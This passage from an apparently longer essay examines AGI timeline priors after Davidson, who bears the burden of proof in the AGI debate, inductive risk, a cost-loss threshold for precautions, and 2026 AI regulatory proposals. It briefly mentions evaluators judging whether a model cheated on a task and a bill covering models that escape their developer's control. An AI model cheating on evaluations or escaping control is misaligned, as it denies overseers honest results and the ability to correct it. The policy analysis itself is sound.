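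Davidson listed 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumed a 25 per cent chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to p = 1/300. He also considered how often transformative technologies appear and how quickly mathematicians solve notable conjectures. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and favours a value of p between 1/1,000 and 1/100.

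In the lower rows, 70 years of failure hardly change the result, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence so far. Very low forecasts in this model therefore come mostly from the starting assumption, not the record of failure.

The formula also assumes that AGI is possible, since the chance of success approaches 100 per cent as m grows. With p = 1/300, AGI is unlikely in the next decade but has a 45 per cent chance within 300 years. Davidson therefore adds a separate probability, initially 10 to 20 per cent, that AGI is impossible. Failure so far is strong evidence of impossibility only for people who expected quick success. After 70 failures, an initial 10 per cent probability of impossibility should rise to only about 12 per cent with p = 1/300, but to 89 per cent with Laplace's rule.

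Davidson also counted trials by research effort and by computing power. Both were growing fast, which raised the estimates. In 2021 he put the overall chance of AGI by 2036 at 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called Davidson's model "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to pick out a "first trial" for AGI and assign it a probability. Davidson admits that AI research isn't literally a series of identical trials. He also tried a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years its yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of the original model's.

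A more important limitation is that the model leaves out how capable AI has become. The 2.6 per cent figure would be the same if the programs of 2026 still couldn't play draughts. Davidson meant such figures as a starting point, which people should then adjust for evidence about how close AI has come. The calculation also assumes that AGI hasn't been achieved yet, so anyone who thinks it has would reject the calculation.

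### No default, only probabilities

The remaining option is to drop defaults and give each claim a probability. A sceptic would say "I put this at 5 per cent, because ambitious projects usually take longer than people expect" instead of "the burden of proof is on you". The other side can then question the reason or suggest a better comparison.

If a believer replies "I put it at 90 per cent", the two can still test that prior by applying the same reasoning to other cases. Davidson, for example, supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If his method implied that several would arrive within a decade, it would probably be too optimistic about AGI too. He used this check to argue for keeping p below 1/100, though he put little weight on the exact number.

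Probabilities are the best of the four options, partly because they let someone treat the five claims about AGI differently. A person can be 95 per cent sure that AGI is possible in principle, give it a 40 per cent chance by 2040 and doubt that any current system qualifies. No single null hypothesis could express all that. Probabilities also make it clear what two people disagree about, though they don't settle what to do, which depends as well on how bad it would be to be wrong.

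The only starting probability to avoid is exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who took "impossible until built" to mean a probability of zero could never change their mind, even after somebody had built such a system.

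## Who has to prove what?

People on every side of the AGI debate say that somebody else has the burden of proof. One common rule puts it on whoever makes a claim. Data Skeptic's *A Musing on the Difference Between Humans and Machines* puts it on anyone who says that humans are more special than anything engineers could ever build. Critics of AI companies often say that whoever wants to build the technology should have to show that it is safe. The philosopher Max More puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict a technology, under his "proactionary principle", which he proposed as an alternative to precaution.

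These rules apply to different questions. One is the factual question of whether a computer could match a brain, and the other is whether a company should be free to build such a computer, a decision that depends on consequences as well as evidence. So someone can consistently expect sceptics to argue that a computer couldn't match a brain and companies to argue that building one would be safe.

### Having evidence and producing it

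Under the rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it, both sides have a burden of proof, because "AGI is impossible" is as much a claim as "AGI is possible". Only someone who makes neither claim has nothing to prove.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* separates the duty to have evidence for a belief from the duty to produce that evidence in a discussion. Similarly, a foreign visitor to the United States needs a visa throughout the trip but only sometimes has to show it. When people only want to know the truth, both sides have the same duty to have evidence, because anything that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount.

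The duty to produce evidence can fall more heavily on one side because people have limited time. Nobody normally has to defend the statement that dinosaurs are extinct, but someone who says the Crimean War was faked should give a reason before anyone else searches the archives. Asking whoever already has the records also saves effort, which is why tax authorities ask people to document their own income. Once someone has produced good evidence for a claim, the claim has a presumption in its favour, and whoever disagrees has to respond.

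The philosopher William Lycan holds that if something is not obviously impossible, anyone who calls it impossible should give an argument. This is a reasonable rule for who should speak next in a debate, but it is too generous as a guide to belief because it would let people believe that AGI is possible without any evidence.

A presumption is also a tactical advantage. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, repeats Richard Whately's nineteenth-century warning that a side that gives up its presumption is like an army that leaves a strong fort and loses in the open field. A sceptic who says only "you haven't shown that AGI is possible" keeps the advantage. Landgrebe and Smith put the burden on AGI's proponents, but they give up the advantage by also claiming that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They have to defend that claim even if every argument for AGI fails.

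Skeptics need a better reason to call human-level general intelligence in silicon impossible than that nobody has proved it possible. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes the legal scholar Richard Gaskins's summary of that style of argument: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Believers argue the same way when they treat the failure of an impossibility proof as a sign that AGI is coming.

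### What courts do with a tie

Courts need a rule for evenly balanced evidence because every case has to end in a ruling. According to New York State Courts' *What is burden of proof*, the burden of proof decides who loses when there is no evidence or the answer is too hard to find. When both sides produce evidence and it balances, the side with the burden of persuasion loses.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the outcome depended on who had the burden of persuasion. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged a Maryland school district's plan for his education. An administrative judge gave them the burden and ruled against them. After a federal court moved the burden to the school district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, because it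 usually falls on whoever asks a court to change something.

The parents had argued that the burden should fall on whoever has the relevant information. The Court recognised that principle but called it far from universal. It also thought the law already addressed the imbalance in information by giving parents access to the school's records and the right to an independent evaluation.

Nobody has to rule on whether AGI is possible, so someone who finds the evidence balanced can say so and give each answer a probability of 50 per cent. A rule for breaking ties is useful only when people have to act, such as when a regulator must allow or block a model's release. Even then, the rule may rarely matter, since the Court remarked that very few cases are evenly balanced.

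### The burden for each claim

| Claim about AGI on silicon | What someone who asserts it owes | What someone who denies it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | A reason to think some program could do what brains do | A law of logic or nature that prevents this |
| Possible in practice | A reason to think people could get the method, computing power and data | A specific obstacle, and a reason to think it will last |
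| Likely by some date | A probability and the evidence behind it | A lower probability and the evidence behind that |
| Inevitable | A reason why neither failure, disaster nor a decision to stop could prevent it | One realistic way it might never happen |
| Already here | A definition, a named system and results that cover the definition | An ability that the definition requires and the system lacks |

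The right-hand column is for people who say a claim is false. Someone who merely doubts the claim needs only to explain why the evidence so far isn't enough.

Given the argument from the physical brain, anyone who says human-level general intelligence in silicon is impossible in principle has to explain why. Lucas and Penrose accepted that duty, whether or not their arguments succeed.

Data Skeptic's post puts the burden of proof on sceptics, but it also describes what a good argument against AGI in practice might look like. An intelligent program might need a particular string of data, a sort of key, that would take impossibly long to work out from scratch. Humans might carry something like it in their genes through extraordinary luck. There is no evidence that such a key exists, and the post's author isn't convinced that it does. But an argument of this kind would meet the sceptic's burden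 if someone could support it, because it names a specific obstacle.

Anyone who predicts that AGI will or won't arrive by a given date, such as 2040, needs evidence for the prediction.

The claim that AGI is inevitable needs the most proof and is the easiest to deny. Even Chalmers, who expects AGI within centuries, makes an exception for disasters and deliberate decisions to stop. So van Rooij and her colleagues, whose theorem doesn't show that AGI is unattainable, are still right to demand an argument from people who call it inevitable.

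A company that says AGI is already here usually holds most of the evidence, so it should publish its model's failures along with its successes. Critics also have a duty to name their tests in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did.

### When mistakes are costly

The duty to have evidence also becomes uneven when people have to act. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* gives the example of a man who has to borrow a ladder to clean some gutters. He needs good evidence that the ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that the ladder is unsafe, because clean gutters are worth much less to him than his life.

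Staying on the ground doesn't commit him to believing that the ladder is dangerous. In a similar example from Walton, someone picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. It makes sense to handle it as if it were loaded, even if it probably isn't.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid such judgements either. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Showing that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should take much stronger evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

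Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 8 per cent accepts the hypothesis that 8 per cent is the right figure.

The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that inductive risk also arises earlier, while researchers are collecting and sorting their data. In one of her examples, experts examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Experts who count the borderline slides as cancer make dioxin look more dangerous than those who don't. METR's staff face a similar choice when they decide whether a model cheated on a task.

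Douglas thinks the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence is enough, but can't count as evidence themselves. Neither fear of AGI nor the hope of getting rich from it makes AGI any more likely.

### A threshold for acting

A simple rule shows how much probability is enough. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Taking the precaution is worthwhile on average if

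p × L > C

or, dividing both sides by L,

p > C / L

If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a $50 loss, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. Someone who is 97 per cent sure the loss won't happen should still pay. This is why people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the precaution would prevent only half of the 50, L is 25 and the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

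Here p is the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability of AGI unless AGI would certainly cause the loss. One person might give AGI a 30 per cent chance by some date and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it arrives, which makes the chance of disaster 3 per cent, below the 4 per cent threshold. Another might give AGI only a 10 per cent chance of arriving but a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does. That makes the chance of disaster 5 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the person who is more sceptical about AGI has the stronger reason to take the precaution.

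The same evidence can also be enough for one decision but too weak for another. Someone unsure whether METR's trend will continue might refuse to put their savings into AI shares but still support safety research in case it does.

### Pascal's Wager and the price of caution

If the loss is big enough, the rule seems to justify almost anything. For example, if the loss is a trillion and the cost is 1, the threshold probability is one in a trillion. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* compares campaigns about AI risk to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any ordinary sacrifice.

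There is a serious objection to any rule that requires acting on tiny probabilities. For every far-fetched story in which a precaution saves the world, someone can invent another in which it dooms the world, perhaps by delaying a vaccine. When nobody can tell which story is more likely, the rule gives no guidance.

The comparison doesn't work as well for probabilities of a few per cent, which people act on all the time. Davidson's starting estimate, before any adjustment for how capable AI had become, was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. That is high enough for a reasonable person to take AGI into account when making decisions. But it is only the chance that AGI arrives, so anyone who wants an expensive precaution still has to argue that AGI would be dangerous and that the precaution would help.

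Precautions can also do harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict rule against taking risks would forbid everything, even precautions, because they too carry risks. Slowing AI down could delay medical treatments, for example. Those lost benefits count towards C, the total downside of the precaution. If they raise C from 1 to 10, the threshold for preventing a loss of 50 rises from 2 to 20 per cent.

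Courts have had to deal with harm on both sides. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence must be before a state can commit someone to a mental hospital against their will. It explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides. The Court rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might be unable to meet that standard and people might go without treatment they needed. But it required more than a balance of probabilities, which is enough in most civil cases.

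AI policy has the same problem. A law that required developers to prove beyond doubt that a new model is harmless would effectively block every new model, because no developer can prove that. If regulators instead had to prove that a model will cause a catastrophe, they could seldom restrict one.

### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

The numbers in these calculations are often little better than guesses, but that alone isn't a reason to ignore the risk. If someone thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, which is above the 2 per cent threshold in the first example. The even split is also a guess, which is a reason to prefer precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, and to look for better evidence.

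Some people go further and treat uncertainty as reassuring. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction caused by AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and that people should take the plunge.

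Alexander asks what the argument would imply if astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. He considers three ways to defend Cowen:

- **Disasters of this kind are rare.** Perhaps none of a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity. But one could equally count the times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one. The answer depends on which comparison people choose, and Cowen doesn't argue for his.
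- **Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes.** This would make it unlikely only if all the outcomes were about equally probable. Otherwise people could make themselves safer by thinking up more outcomes.
- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus could spread between people, when in fact nobody had studied the question.

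A better version of Cowen's argument is that if nobody can predict what AI will do, nobody can predict what restricting it will do either, so people who are sure that a pause would make the world safer are also claiming to know too much. This is a fair point against confident plans, but it doesn't support the conclusion that things will be fine. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to an optimistic philosophy blogger, notes that unpredictability counts against extreme confidence in either direction.

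Alexander's own rule also has a weakness. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability, but the rule can't work for every statement at once, as the example of superintelligence by 2050 and by 2100 showed. Even a rough guess requires some background knowledge.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect many arguments of the form "we are unsure, so don't worry". They reply that we can sometimes prepare for things that are hard to predict. One argument they reject deserves a better answer. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific protections against AGI, before anyone understands AGI, to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. If he is right, early precautions prevent very little, so L is small however likely the disaster is. His argument was more convincing in 2015,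 when he made it, than it is today, because researchers can now test safety measures on highly capable systems.

### Who carries the burden in the proposals of 2026?

Lawmakers and AI companies made several proposals in the autumn of 2026 that would allocate the burden in very different ways.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | If nobody can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must show a judge that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |
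| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on superintelligence | No evidence of safety would be enough | Superintelligence stays illegal |
| The same act, on other advanced AI | Developers must win federal approval | They can't deploy the system |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers must show that they have adequate safeguards | AI should stay below the limit |

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. If the Commerce Department found such a risk, it would have to ask a federal judge to shut the model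 down, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Companies would still have to produce much of the evidence. The Schaffer case was similar, in that the parents had to persuade the judge but the school had to open its records. Companies would have to test their models, publish what they found and let independent evaluators examine the models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. This system works only if the evaluators can find out what they need to know. Companies would be allowed to pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result.

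The word "imminent" makes the government's burden of proof much heavier. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The standard then was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A model could meet that standard by making a disaster more likely over the next few years, but that risk might not count as imminent. A competing bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill.

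Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would put almost all of the burden of proof on developers. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency writes safety rules. Developers would then need government approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

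*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover AGI too. But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that mentions only AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, which would leave human-level AI legal. The choice of definition could decide whether someone goes to prison, for up to 20 years. A prosecutor would presumably have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a machine had reached the human level, and researchers still can't agree on whether any has.

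Sanders defends the bill by arguing that L in the threshold, the harm from a mistake, is enormous. He told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel. President Trump thinks that C, the benefits lost through precaution, is enormous. He told the United Nations that he wouldn't stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

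The proposal puts a burden of persuasion on developers but doesn't specify whom they have to persuade. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it relies on agreement between companies and doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a law that would let public agencies or licensed third parties test models and block their training or deployment.

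Someone who thinks AGI is impossible could still support Anthropic's draft bill, because a program doesn't need general intelligence to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Altman and Brockman's limits presuppose at least a real possibility that AI could exceed human intelligence, although monitoring the models would be useful either way. The ban on superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence is a real possibility, but it would do little harm otherwise, since it would forbid something nobody could build. The pause would be disruptive in either case, because it would stop work on systems that people already know how to make.
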